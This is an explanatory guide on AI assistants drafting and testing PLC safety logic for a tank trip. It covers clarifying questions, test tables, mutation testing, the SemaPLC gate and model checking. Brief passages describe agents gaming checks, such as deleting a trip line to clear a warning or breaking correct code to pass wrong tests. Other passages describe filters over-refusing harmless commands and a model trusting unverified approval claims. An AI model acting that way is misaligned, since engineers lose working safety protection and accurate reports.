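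Coding models have tended to guess rather than ask. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that leading code models wrote code without seeking clarification in over 63% of ambiguous cases. When models did ask about incomplete requests, the share of correct first attempts rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five exchanges. These results come from older models working on general software, and newer models may ask more readily. The gain from asking should carry over better than the 63% figure, because asking gives the model information it could not have had otherwise.

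Models also have trouble distinguishing complete requests from incomplete ones, according to the same survey, so a model that is simply told to ask more often will ask some pointless questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) first uses a classifier to decide whether a request is clear enough to code. If it isn't, a second model, trained to write clarifying questions, writes one.

The assistant can also ask about a concrete case. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes TiCoder, which generates test cases to help the user clarify what the program should do. For the tank, an assistant might ask, "The level is at 96% and someone presses Reset. Should the valve stay shut?" Most engineers can answer that faster than "What is the reset priority?", and the answer can be used as a test.

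Engineers can measure how their plant's assistant behaves before relying on it. The benchmark *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) requires a model to respond with either code or one clarifying question. An engineer could copy that design with 20 complete requests and 20 that each lack one safety-relevant fact, such as the switch wiring, then count how often the assistant guesses the missing fact and how often it asks an unnecessary question.

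### What a model's confidence is worth

Engineers may want to ask the assistant how sure it is that a program is correct. The answer is useful only if the assistant is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the programs it rates as 90% certain are correct. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) warns that when a model is poorly calibrated, people can accept insecure code because the model produced it with high confidence. It adds that earlier work mostly tested confidence on general tasks or on whether code works, not on whether it is secure. Trips and interlocks may have the same problem. A model's confidence could be fairly reliable on whether its filling logic works but unreliable on whether the trip still works if a wire breaks.

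An assistant's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help an engineer find the faulty programs. About 88% of the compiled programs in CycleBench were correct, so an assistant that reported 88% confidence in every one would be almost perfectly calibrated. But the engineer couldn't use those identical scores to decide which programs to check.

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) notes that the probabilities a model assigns to its own text can be a good signal of correctness even when they are somewhat too high or too low. Rescaling can correct them, but it requires many programs already known to be correct or incorrect, and few plants have those. Chat products also rarely show these probabilities. A sentence such as "I'm confident this is correct" does not report them, and an engineer should give it little weight.

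Comparing several drafts works better because it identifies particular lines. An engineer can ask for the same program five times, in separate conversations, and compare how the drafts behave. If three drafts let `Reset` clear the trip at high level and two don't, the request probably didn't specify whether it should. ClarifyGPT, a research system that both surveys describe, uses this kind of inconsistency to detect ambiguous requests.

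Disagreement between drafts suggests that information is missing, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is. In the answerability audit, Qwen gave the same verdict all five times in only 19 of 50 cases when it had the rules but not the state, and in 49 once it had the state. But Mistral 7B, given only the command, repeated its verdict in all 50 cases even though it was guessing and could not distinguish a single pair.

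A failed check is the best signal of the three. If a test shows the valve open during a trip, either the program or the test is wrong, and somebody has to find out which. CycleGen, the method with the best results on CycleBench, also relies on tests to choose among its drafts. A passed check proves only what it covers, so the assistant should report exactly what it ran, for example "compiled without errors; no simulation" rather than "tested".

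### One request, two replies

Suppose an engineer asks for Structured Text that fills the tank to 80%, closes the inlet valve if the high-level switch operates, and keeps it shut until someone presses reset. The message lists the signals, including one called `HighSwitch`.

A poor reply produces this at once:

```
IF HighSwitch THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF Reset THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
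InletValve := FillRequest AND (Level < 80.0) AND NOT Tripped;
```

Below the code, the assistant adds that this is only an example and that a qualified professional should review and thoroughly test it before any safety-critical use. That advice applies to every control program, so it doesn't help the engineer find the problems in this one. The assistant doesn't mention that it guessed what TRUE means in the first line, that a power cut may clear the trip, or that a jammed reset button will clear the trip as soon as the level drops.

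A good reply begins with a question: if the wire to the high-level switch breaks, does the PLC input read the same as a high level? It also asks whether the site's hazard study counts on this trip, because in that case the trip belongs in a separate safety system. It then offers a provisional draft, with a new name for the switch signal and a comment at each line that depends on a guess:

```
VAR RETAIN              (* ASSUMED: a trip survives a power cut *)
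    Tripped    : BOOL;
    ResetPress : R_TRIG;
END_VAR

ResetPress(CLK := Reset);
IF NOT HighOK THEN      (* CONFIRM: FALSE at high level AND on a broken wire *)
    Tripped := TRUE;    (* ASSUMED: high level wins over Reset *)
ELSIF ResetPress.Q THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;   (* CONFIRM: filling may restart at once *)
END_IF;

InletValve := FillRequest
    AND (Level < 80.0)  (* ASSUMED: Level is in percent *)
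    AND NOT Tripped;    (* CONFIRM: the valve shuts when this is FALSE *)
```

The reply ends by saying that nobody has compiled or run the program, and lists what remains to be done:

- With the tank half full, disconnect the switch wire and check that the valve shuts.
- Press `Reset` while `HighOK` is FALSE and check that the trip stays on.
- Hold `Reset` down through a complete trip.
- Cut and restore the power while the trip is on.
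- Simulate a level reading of 62%, operate the switch and check that the valve itself has moved.
- Compare the displayed level with a measured one.

Each comment disappears when someone confirms it, and a reviewer can search for any that are left.

The good reply also guesses about the wiring while it waits for an answer, but its guess is the safer one:

| Draft | Input is TRUE when healthy, FALSE at high level or with a broken wire | Input is FALSE when healthy or with a broken wire, TRUE at high level |
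|---|---|---|
| Poor: trips on TRUE | The tank will not fill, so someone notices | Works until the wire breaks, then fails silently |
| Good: trips on FALSE | Works, and a broken wire causes a trip | The tank will not fill, so someone notices |

If the good draft's guess is wrong, the engineer finds out on the first attempt to fill the tank. The reply should recommend changing the wiring and warn against the obvious repair, deleting `NOT`, because a broken wire could then disable the trip.

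### When to draft and when to decline

The assistant rarely needs to refuse a request outright. It can usually write the code if the user provides certain facts or approvals, or help with the problem behind the request.

| Request | Response | What should come with it |
|---|---|---|
| A daily report of tank levels | Draft | Confirmation that it cannot write to the controller |
| A new filling sequence | Draft | Marked assumptions and a list of tests |
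| A 10-second delay on the trip | Draft with conditions | The time between high level and overflow; a fresh look at the hazard study |
| A key-operated bypass for testing the switch | Draft with conditions | A time limit, an alarm while it is active, and a named person who may use it |
| A trip limit with no plant data | Decline to choose | An undeclared name in the code and a list of the data needed |
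| A statement that the trip meets SIL 2 | Decline | The evidence an assessor would want to see |
| Forcing `HighOK` to TRUE so that tonight's delivery can finish | Decline | Help in finding out why the trip acted |

The last of these is the hardest, because the engineer may be right. Suppose a delivery has stopped, the trip is on and the screen shows 62%. The engineer concludes that the switch has failed and asks for one line of code to override it. If the switch has failed, the override lets a half-empty tank fill. If the transmitter is stuck, as the gauge was at Buncefield, the tank is nearly full and the override will make it overflow. The request and the screen are identical in both cases, so, as with the pairs in the answerability audit, the assistant cannot work out which case it is from the message alone.

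The assistant should say that the two instruments disagree and that it can't tell which is right. It can suggest an independent measurement of the level, help search the logs for a reading that stopped changing, and draft a bypass request for the person authorised to decide. It should not supply the line of code in the meantime, even with a warning, because that line is all anyone needs to remove the last protection.

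A claim that someone has already approved the bypass doesn't change this much, because the assistant can't verify the claim from text alone. Taukoor and colleagues gave a small model ten commands that claimed approval without evidence, and it proposed the action for all ten, even when instructed to refuse unsafe commands. For code that will go through the plant's change procedure, the assistant can usually take an engineer's word, since other people will check the approval before anything runs. An agent connected to the plant needs the approval from a system it can trust, not from the conversation.

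Bad changes to protection rarely look like sabotage, and refusing a request like the one behind the Taum Sauk logic change would help no one. It would be better for the assistant to warn against requiring both probes to trip before the pumps stop, and to offer a separate delay on each probe, which filters out brief waves and still lets either probe stop the pumps. If the engineer insists on requiring both probes, the assistant can draft the change with the warning written beside the line, where the reviewer will see it.

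### The cost of refusals and warnings

Refusing to help a legitimate engineer also creates safety risks. The pump still has to run, so the engineer writes the logic by hand late in the shift, turns to a less careful assistant, or rewords the request to leave out the word "trip". Rewording is probably the worst of these, because it hides the fact that would have prompted the assistant to ask the right questions.

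Filters that read only the text can refuse many commands, including harmless ones. Taukoor and colleagues ran two such filters, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3, on commands to industrial equipment. Granite flagged 85 of 87 commands to bypass a protection, but also 26 of 49 commands the researchers had labelled harmless. Llama Guard flagged only two of the harmless commands but missed 34 of the 87 bypass commands.

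Suppose a plant sends 1,000 such commands and ten of them ask for a bypass. At those rates, the filters would produce roughly the following:

| Filter | Bypass requests flagged | Harmless commands flagged | Share of flags that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 | 9.8 of 10 | 525 of 990 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.1 of 10 | 40 of 990 | 13% |

With Granite, about 54 of every 55 warnings would be false. Anyone who dismisses dozens of false warnings will probably dismiss the real one too, so Granite's better detection rate may not mean better protection. These figures come from a small set of invented commands, and real engineers' requests may be easier or harder to classify. But dangerous requests are rare in any normal plant, so even a modest false-alarm rate will produce more false warnings than real ones.

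Giving the assistant more information reduces needless refusals better than using a more permissive filter does. Given only the text, Mistral Small denied all 49 harmless commands. When it also had the equipment's rules, it denied 18 of them and still denied all 35 commands with out-of-range values. An assistant that has the permitted pump speed has no reason to treat every speed change as suspect.

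The assistant should keep its warnings few and specific. A warning that identifies a line of the program and a consequence, such as "a broken wire here disables the trip", gives the engineer something to act on. The assistant should not add a general caution to its replies, even those about trips. If it says nothing about safety when it drafts a level report, the engineer is more likely to read its warning about a valve.

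### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

AI companies publish rules for how they want their models to behave and rules that restrict what customers may do with them. Both are relevant to this work.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists clarifying questions as a remedy for misunderstood tasks and expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes. Under the edition of 29 October 2026, models should likewise be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), reports that the model should seek clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative. The model should also warn people about consequences they may have overlooked, but not replace their judgement with its own.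 This approach suits the Taum Sauk request, where the assistant should state the danger and let the engineer and the reviewer decide.

Under the new edition, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if a task appears to be a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This matters when an agent is working on a controller that everyone believes is a test unit but that is still wired to a live valve. However, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the top level, which nobody can override, to one that a user can. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. An engineer can't predict from such general principles what a model will do in a hard case like the stopped delivery.

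Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An engineer can write a test for a rule such as "seek clarification" more easily than for a virtue, though judgement may work better in situations that no rule covers. Both documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A plant should not count a published behaviour rule as a safeguard.

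The usage rules are more specific about equipment, and Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened or clarified theirs in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced controls, in force from 12 November, for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and product safety components.

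| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting control code that a qualified engineer reviews before it runs | No specific prohibition; the review supplies the human check that high-stakes uses need | Exempt from the rules on physical actions |
| An agent that moves plant equipment without human approval | Prohibited for high-stakes actions in the sensitive areas | Allowed under conditions where a fault could injure people |
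| Sabotaging infrastructure | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets three conditions for the autonomous case. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic's service drops. Any operating limits needed for safety, such as pressure or temperature, must come from the equipment or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output. For the tank, the 80% limit and the trip would have to run in the PLC or a safety system. Instructing the agent to keep the level below 80% would not meet this third condition.

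OpenAI's rule is stricter about autonomy because it requires human review, while Anthropic accepts having a person who can intervene. Anthropic's conditions are closer to engineering practice, and an engineer can verify each one on site. They also cover agents that trigger or override emergency shutoffs and alarms.

Anthropic's policy is ambiguous about whether water and power companies may use an AI agent to run their plants. Its main rule on critical infrastructure prohibits destruction, disruption and unauthorised access, and the policy states that it does not exclude any industry as such. But a reminder in the section on physical actions describes the general standards as prohibiting "actions related to" critical infrastructure, which could cover an agent that runs a pumping station properly. The narrower reading, which prohibits only harmful or unauthorised actions, fits the rest of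 the policy better. A utility planning such an agent should still get Anthropic's interpretation in writing before building it.

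## Testing the program scan by scan

Once the engineer has answered the assistant's questions, the draft is ready to test. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort, and each can find faults that the earlier ones miss.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compile in the vendor's own tool | Syntax errors, wrong types, missing names | Whether the program does the right thing |
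| Static analysis | Suspicious patterns, such as an output written in two places | Which of the two writes should win |
| Run against a simulated process | Wrong outputs, wrong order, a tank that overflows | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Run on a test controller like the one on site | Actual scan time, input scaling, what survives a power cut | Whether the plant's wiring and equipment match the drawings |

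Tests should use the compiler for the controller on site, because the same program can produce different results under another compiler. Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, ran the same programs in their own simulator and through the open-source compiler Matiec. The outputs differed in nine of 144 comparisons, each time because one tool converted times to numbers in seconds and the other in milliseconds. A five-second delay, for example, would become 5 in one tool and 5,000 in the other. The language standard leaves the choice of unit to the vendor.

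Successful compilation, even with the right compiler, shows little about how a program will behave. Kim and colleagues took programs that had compiled in CODESYS and ran them on simulated machinery. In 179 of 452 cases, the program failed its task, broke a safety constraint or did both.

### The order fault in static analysis

Static analysis can catch the order fault in the tank program before anyone runs it. Rule *SA0004* in the analysis tool from Beckhoff, an automation supplier, checks for outputs written in more than one place, which coding rule CP12 forbids, so it should flag the faulty program. Beckhoff's example uses variables tied directly to output terminals, so an engineer should first try the rule on a known bad program that handles outputs the way the site does.

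The warning does not show which line is wrong. If someone deletes the statement that closes the valve on a trip, the warning disappears and the valve behaves as before. An assistant told only to clear the warnings could easily do this.

The rule also has an exception. It allows several writes if they are in different branches of one `IF` or `CASE` statement, and CODESYS's *SA0004* describes the same exception. This version of the order fault therefore gets no warning:

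```
IF FillRequest AND (Level < 80.0) THEN
    InletValve := TRUE;
ELSIF Tripped THEN
    InletValve := FALSE;
ELSE
    InletValve := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The program checks the filling condition first, so it never reaches the trip while the level reads below 80%. Only running the program or reading it carefully will reveal this.

### A test table for the tank

Each row in the table below is one scan. Each new letter starts a new test with no trip stored. Someone should fill in the "Expected valve" column from the requirements before looking at the code. The last column shows what the faulty program does.

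| Scan | What happens | FillRequest | Level | HighOK | Reset | Expected valve | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Normal fill: no request yet | FALSE | 50% | TRUE | FALSE | closed | closed |
| A2 | Operator requests filling | TRUE | 50% | TRUE | FALSE | open | open |
| A3 | Almost full enough | TRUE | 79.9% | TRUE | FALSE | open | open |
| A4 | Full enough | TRUE | 80.0% | TRUE | FALSE | closed | closed |
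| B1 | Transmitter stuck at 62% | TRUE | 62% | TRUE | FALSE | open | open |
| B2 | Liquid reaches the high switch | TRUE | 62% | FALSE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
| C1 | Filling with a sound switch wire | TRUE | 50% | TRUE | FALSE | open | open |
| C2 | Switch wire breaks | TRUE | 50% | FALSE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
| C3 | Loose wire touches again | TRUE | 50% | TRUE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
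| D1 | High level, transmitter stuck | TRUE | 62% | FALSE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
| D2 | Reset pressed while still high | TRUE | 62% | FALSE | TRUE | closed | **open** |
| D3 | Level drops, button still held | TRUE | 62% | TRUE | TRUE | closed | **open** |
| D4 | Button released | TRUE | 62% | TRUE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
| D5 | Reset pressed again | TRUE | 62% | TRUE | TRUE | open | open |
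| E1 | Trip before a power loss | TRUE | 50% | FALSE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
| E2 | First scan after power returns | TRUE | 50% | TRUE | FALSE | closed | **open** |
| E3 | Reset pressed | TRUE | 50% | TRUE | TRUE | open | open |

Row B2 is the first to catch the order fault, and eight later rows catch it too. The normal-fill rows all pass.

Every row that catches the fault combines an active trip with a level reading below 80%, because the valve depends on the trip only at those readings. Test D therefore uses a stuck transmitter instead of a true reading of 96%.

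Row D5 assumes that filling may restart as soon as someone presses `Reset`. If the site requires the operator to make a new request first, the expected value is "closed", and the program treated as correct so far needs changing.

Engineers can run such tables automatically with TcUnit for Beckhoff controllers or with CODESYS Test Manager. At ten scans a second, the whole tank table takes less than two seconds. *Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers often skip this step and leave testing to factory acceptance or commissioning.

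### A simulated tank and a test controller

The test table supplies fixed sensor readings, while a simulated process changes the readings in response to the program's outputs. After each scan, the simulator uses those outputs to calculate the tank's state one scan interval later, then calculates the next sensor readings from that state.

With the transmitter stuck at 62%, a simulated tank controlled by the faulty program fills past the switch and overflows. Row B2 only requires the program to command the valve to close, but the simulation also shows how long the protection takes. If the valve takes 30 seconds to shut and the pipeline delivers 15 cubic metres a minute, up to 7.5 cubic metres still enter the tank, which had room for 45 in the earlier example.

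A simulation can only reveal problems that its builder thought to include. Kim and colleagues, for example, model how long each device takes to respond, but not contact forces or parts that bend. If the simulated valve always closes, no test will show what happens when it jams, so the engineer should deliberately add slow valves and stuck sensors.

CycleBench's simulated clock also ignores how long the computer takes, so a program too slow for its controller would pass. On a test controller, the engineer can read the actual scan time and look for the overrun warning. The engineer can also feed the input a known electrical signal for a full tank and check which number the program receives. This would expose a scaling mistake such as 32,767 instead of 27,648. Switching the controller off and on repeats test E with real memory. No live equipment should be connected at this stage.

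### Why every scan needs checking

A test can trigger a fault and still miss it if it doesn't check the outputs at the right moment. Chen and colleagues measured this on the 157 programs from five models that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Using the same programs and inputs, they varied only how often they compared the outputs with the correct ones.

| Scans compared | Failures missed, out of 157 | Apparent pass rate |
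|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.53% |
| Every second scan | 11 (7.01%) | 80.27% |
| Every fifth scan | 34 (21.66%) | 81.79% |
| Every tenth scan | 47 (29.94%) | 82.66% |
| Last scan only | 98 (62.42%) | 86.05% |

The first row is zero by definition, because the researchers found the 157 failures by comparing every scan. In the next three rows, they also compared the first and last scan of each test but still missed failures.

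In 144 of the 157 failures, the outputs became correct again at some point before the test ended, and in 115 no run of wrong scans lasted longer than five. The reset that hid GPT-4o's shift-register mistake is one example. Another program was supposed to turn on a light when a sensor detected motion. It called its timer before passing it the current sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late, and the output was correct after that.

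The same thing happens in the tank table. In row D5, the correct and faulty programs both open the valve, so a tester who looked only at the end of test D would miss four wrong scans.

Whether occasional checks find a fault is partly luck. When Chen and colleagues checked every fifth scan, the number of failures they missed ranged from 19 to 44, depending on which scan they started from.

A one-scan mismatch needs an explanation before anyone dismisses it. Although a valve hardly moves during one wrong scan, a latch or counter that reads the wrong value can keep the error long after the output looks right.

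Watching the SCADA screen during a test is a poor substitute for recording every scan. At typical scan rates, a screen that updates every five seconds shows only one in every 50 to 500 scans.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would notice a mistake. The engineer makes one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `AND` with `OR`, and reruns the tests. The altered program is called a mutant, and the tests catch it if at least one of them fails. For the tank:

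| Planted fault | First row that catches it |
|---|---|
| `FillRequest AND` becomes `FillRequest OR` | A1 |
| `NOT HighOK` becomes `HighOK` | A2 |
| `< 80.0` becomes `<= 80.0` | A4 |
| The program handles `Reset` before `NOT HighOK` | D2 |
| `ResetPress.Q` becomes `Reset` | D3 |
| `RETAIN` is missing | E2 |
| `< 80.0` becomes `<> 80.0` | none |

The last mutant passes all 17 rows. It closes the valve at exactly 80.0%, then opens it again at 80.1% and keeps filling until the trip acts. No row has a level reading above 80%, so the table needs a row at 85% with the valve closed. This gap is easy to overlook when the table already has rows with the valve open and rows with it closed.

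In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) created a public set of such faults for Structured Text. They planted ten in each of 11 programs and kept 108 after removing two that could never affect an output. The faults include changed constants, comparisons, arithmetic and starting values, and an added or missing `NOT`. The researchers then asked models to write tests for the original programs. GPT-5.2's tests caught 93 of the 108 faults, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

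The tests missed the most faults in the longest program, a 211-line sequencer with many timers. GPT-5.2's tests caught five of its ten faults and Claude's caught one. Several of these faults affect an output only after many scans, so a short test ends before they do. Across all programs, GPT-5.2's tests missed three of the ten faults involving `NOT`, and Claude's missed two. Ten faults is a small sample, but a misplaced `NOT` can disable an interlock.

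These scores may also be too generous. Kabir and colleagues counted a fault as caught when the output differed from the test's expected value. If that value was wrong, almost any program would fail the test, including the correct one. An engineer should confirm that the tests pass on the correct program before counting the mutants they catch.

Research on recovering lost programs gives another reason to test rare conditions. Chang and Khan had a model rewrite 47 PLC programs using only recordings of their inputs and outputs. The rewritten programs matched the recordings exactly in 43 cases but did worse on inputs chosen to trigger rarely used behaviour. One pulse generator matched every scan of the recording but only 13% of scans in the harder test. For 31 programs with errors in the harder test, the researchers gave fresh copies of the model one recording of unusual conditions, and average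 agreement on new unusual inputs rose from 80% to 98%. A test that only repeats a normal day's operation can likewise miss errors in rarely used behaviour.

### When the model writes its own tests

An assistant can write tests in seconds. The inputs are often useful, but the expected outputs are much less reliable. In the 2024 study by Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues, GPT-4 produced valid inputs for all ten function blocks, but its expected outputs were correct only in simple cases or where it could use an existing reference function.

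Chen and colleagues checked how much newer models had improved. In a pilot, eight models each wrote tests for 24 tasks from the requirements, before any code existed. Of the 192 sets of tests, 138 were complete enough to run repeatedly on the correct program. The expected outputs in those 138 sets were right in 2,242 of 2,673 scans (83.88%), but only 75 sets (54.35%) were right in every scan.

The 431 wrong scans all fell in the other 63 sets, an average of about seven per set. This suggests that a model often misunderstands one rule and repeats the mistake, so checking only a few rows may be misleading about the rest.

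The pilot also included 50 planted faults. Only 43 of the 192 sets (22%) accepted the correct program and caught at least one fault. Six of the tasks had no planted faults, so their 48 sets could not catch any. Excluding those sets, the share is still only 30%.

A wrong test can do more damage than a missing one, because an agent that must keep editing until every test passes can break a correct program to satisfy it. Konstantinou and colleagues also explain why tests written after the code catch fewer faults. A model bases each word on the text before it, so faults in the code it has already written influence the test.

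A failed test is still worth investigating. When GPT-4 wrote tests for a block that converts decimal numbers to hexadecimal, almost half of the expected results in one set did not match the block's output, and these failures correctly showed that the block mishandled negative numbers. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of general software, concludes that people must validate the expected results. It makes sense to let the assistant suggest inputs and have a person fill in the expected results from the requirements.

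### Choosing among several drafts

Chen and colleagues' CycleGen uses model-written tests in a safer way. The model writes up to six tests, then writes five programs in a separate conversation without seeing the tests. CycleGen tries once to repair each program that fails to compile. It then runs the tests and returns the program that does best, even if it doesn't pass them all. A test that expects the wrong result can make CycleGen choose a worse program, but it can't cause further edits to a correct one.

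| Method | Execution pass rate | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 74.63% | 1,929 |
| First usable of five drafts | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| Five drafts with compiler repair | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| Five drafts with repair and test-based selection | 83.31% | 18,197 |

Most of the improvement came from having five drafts. When tests chose the program, repair added 2.28 percentage points. Choosing by test added 1.62 points when repair was already in use. The full method used more than nine times as many tokens as a single draft. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine its cost.

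Selection corrected 49 results but made ten wrong that would otherwise have been right. In 327 of the 2,408 attempts, none of the five drafts was known to behave correctly, so better selection alone could not have helped. Writing eight drafts instead of five used 38.8% more tokens and did not improve the pass rate.

### A gate that cancels old results

Even good test results become misleading if someone changes the program afterwards. *SemaPLC*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Midea and the robot maker KUKA, describes an agent that must satisfy a separate gate before it can report a task as complete:

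1. The agent reads the existing project, including its variable names and function blocks, and writes the requested part.
2. It reviews the program against the requirements with a checklist, compiles it and runs it with forced inputs.
3. The gate compares each reported result with the log of what the tools did. If the log doesn't support a claimed pass, the result becomes "unchecked".
4. The gate accepts the program only if all the required checks meet their criteria. The delivered file must also match the last version that compiled, and the log must show that the agent loaded and ran a test copy.
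5. If a check fails, the agent may use its messages to repair the program, at most twice for each check.
6. Any edit cancels every earlier result, and the checks start again. The repair count carries on.
7. If the agent runs out of repairs or reaches its overall limit, the gate reports the task as incomplete and lists the results.

Cancelling everything after even a small edit avoids trusting the agent to judge which checks the edit could affect. One changed starting value can affect several. An engineer can apply the same rule manually by storing the test results with the exact version of the program and rerunning the whole table after any change.

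Across seven models, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of 117 single-block tasks, compared with 63.9% for the best of three older systems. A block passes if a formal checker confirms at least 80% of the required properties, so it can pass and still violate some. On 65 tasks inside whole plant projects, SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for the next best system. That score measures how closely the program's outputs match those of a correct program. It leaves out outputs named as alarms or faults, so it is a poor measure of how well SemaPLC programs them.

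The researchers also added the checks one at a time, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Checks in use | Whole-project score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Review against requirements | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compilation | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compilation and a run | 54.1 | 129,000 |

The compilation check brought the largest gain, partly because a program that doesn't compile scores zero. Running the program added another 10.4 points, although the share that compiled rose only from 83.1% to 84.6%. Some of this gain also came from getting more programs to run at all. These gains might differ with another model or a different order of checks.

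With all three checks, 24.4% of the outputs examined still had wrong values. Most of these wrong values (17.3 percentage points) came from tests that pushed an input past its limit. A task can include several such tests, so this doesn't prove that programs do worse outside normal operation.

### The refinery setpoint

One of the project tasks shows how running a program can reveal errors even after it compiles cleanly. A refinery program had to send a controller the value 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. If both happened, it had to send 2,500.

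SemaPLC's first working draft compiled, but it used one fixed value for both the low-flow and fault conditions. When the agent forced a low flow, the output was 2,500 instead of 500. The agent corrected the selection and repeated the checks, and both conditions passed.

The older system Agents4PLC made a different mistake on the same task. Its program set the value for a transmitter fault, then overwrote it with the low-flow value if flow was also low. This is the same order fault as in the tank program. Testing each condition alone would not reveal it, so the test table needs a row in which both occur and the expected value is 2,500.

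### How often accepted programs still fail

Two outside groups have tested adapted versions of SemaPLC. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with the older model GPT-4o and ran it on all 301 CycleBench tasks. Of the 75 programs the gate accepted, six (8%) failed the scan-by-scan comparison.

For comparison, 13.8% of the programs that GPT-4o wrote directly were wrong after they compiled. The gate may have helped, but the accepted programs may also have been for easier tasks. The gate accepted only 75 programs, so their true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 17%. It also accepted only 69 of the 138 correct programs that the rebuilt system wrote. It rejected 42 of the others, and the remaining 27 had no complete or current result.

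Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and the harder test, with simulated machinery. Programs that passed SemaPLC's own checks completed the task in 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety constraint in 81.

A gate can confirm that the checks ran on the delivered version, but not that they are correct. SemaPLC's agent derives the expected outputs from the same requirements as the program, and the researchers acknowledge that both can contain the same misreading. SemaPLC can also compare a program with trusted recordings, but the published experiments did not use this option. Engineers using such a system should supply expected outputs that a person has worked out, including rows like B2 and D2.

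## Proving that a program cannot do a dangerous thing

The tank's test table covers 17 scans, so it can miss a fault that appears only in a scan nobody thought to include, such as one with the level at 85%. A model checker searches every behaviour of a program model for one that violates a stated property. If it completes the search and finds none, no sequence of inputs can make the modelled program break that property. The search can take seconds for a small interlock. The result is reliable only if the model matches the program and the property states the intended requirement, and people or assistants can get either wrong.

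### The tank as states and transitions

Between scans, the correct tank program stores two values that affect what it does next: whether `Tripped` is set, and whether `Reset` was on in the previous scan. Each is TRUE or FALSE, so the program has four states. In every scan it also reads four inputs. Three are TRUE or FALSE, and the program only checks whether the fourth, `Level`, is below 80, so `Level` also has two cases that matter. That gives 16 input combinations in each of the four states, or 64 possible scans. Each scan moves the program from one state to the next, which is called a transition.

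Every run of the tank, however long, is a chain of these 64 transitions. Checking all 64 therefore covers years of operation.

The property comes from the safety requirement: at the end of every scan in which `HighOK` is FALSE, the valve is closed. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, expresses it like this:

```
G (NOT HighOK -> NOT InletValve)
```

`G` means "at every step", where a step is the end of a scan. Checking only then avoids false alarms about temporary values that never reach the output terminal. The arrow means "if, then". "Closed" means the output is FALSE, because a proof about the program cannot show that the valve itself has moved.

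### The order fault and the proof

In the faulty program, which handles the trip first and normal filling afterwards, the search finds a violation in the very first scan. The checker reports it as a counterexample, a sequence of inputs and states that leads to the violation. In this one, `FillRequest` is TRUE, `Level` is 62, and `HighOK` and `Reset` are FALSE:

| Point in the scan | `Tripped` | `InletValve` |
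|---|---|---|
| Start | FALSE | FALSE |
| After the check of `HighOK` | TRUE | FALSE |
| After the trip closes the valve | TRUE | FALSE |
| After normal filling | TRUE | **TRUE** |

Any level below 80 would also give a counterexample. Eight of the 64 transitions violate the property, and in all of them filling is requested, the reading is below 80 and `HighOK` is FALSE. An engineer can add the counterexample to the test table and run it on a test controller. The run also shows whether the violation is real or comes from a mistake in the model.

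In the correct program, `HighOK` is FALSE in 32 of the 64 transitions. In all 32, the first branch sets `Tripped` to TRUE, whatever it was before. Nothing changes `Tripped` again before the last line, which sets the valve to `FillRequest AND (Level < 80.0) AND NOT Tripped`. `NOT Tripped` is FALSE, so the valve is FALSE. This holds for every scan because it doesn't depend on the level, the request or anything that happened earlier.

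### What one property leaves out

A program with no latch at all would also pass. If the last line used `HighOK` in place of `NOT Tripped`, the valve would close at high level and reopen by itself when a loose wire touched again. Ruling this out takes a second property:

```
G (NOT HighOK -> (NOT InletValve W (HighOK AND NewPress)))
```

`W` means "until, if ever", and `NewPress` is TRUE when `Reset` is on in this scan but was off in the previous one. The formula means that once `HighOK` has gone FALSE, the valve stays closed until someone gives `Reset` a new press while `HighOK` is TRUE.

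A program that never opened the valve would satisfy both properties, so the engineer also needs to check that the valve can open. The usual method is to run the checker on the claim that the valve is always closed, and to expect a counterexample.

| Tank program | Closed when `HighOK` is FALSE | Closed until a new reset | Can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | holds | holds | holds |
| Order fault | fails | fails | holds |
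| No latch | holds | fails | holds |
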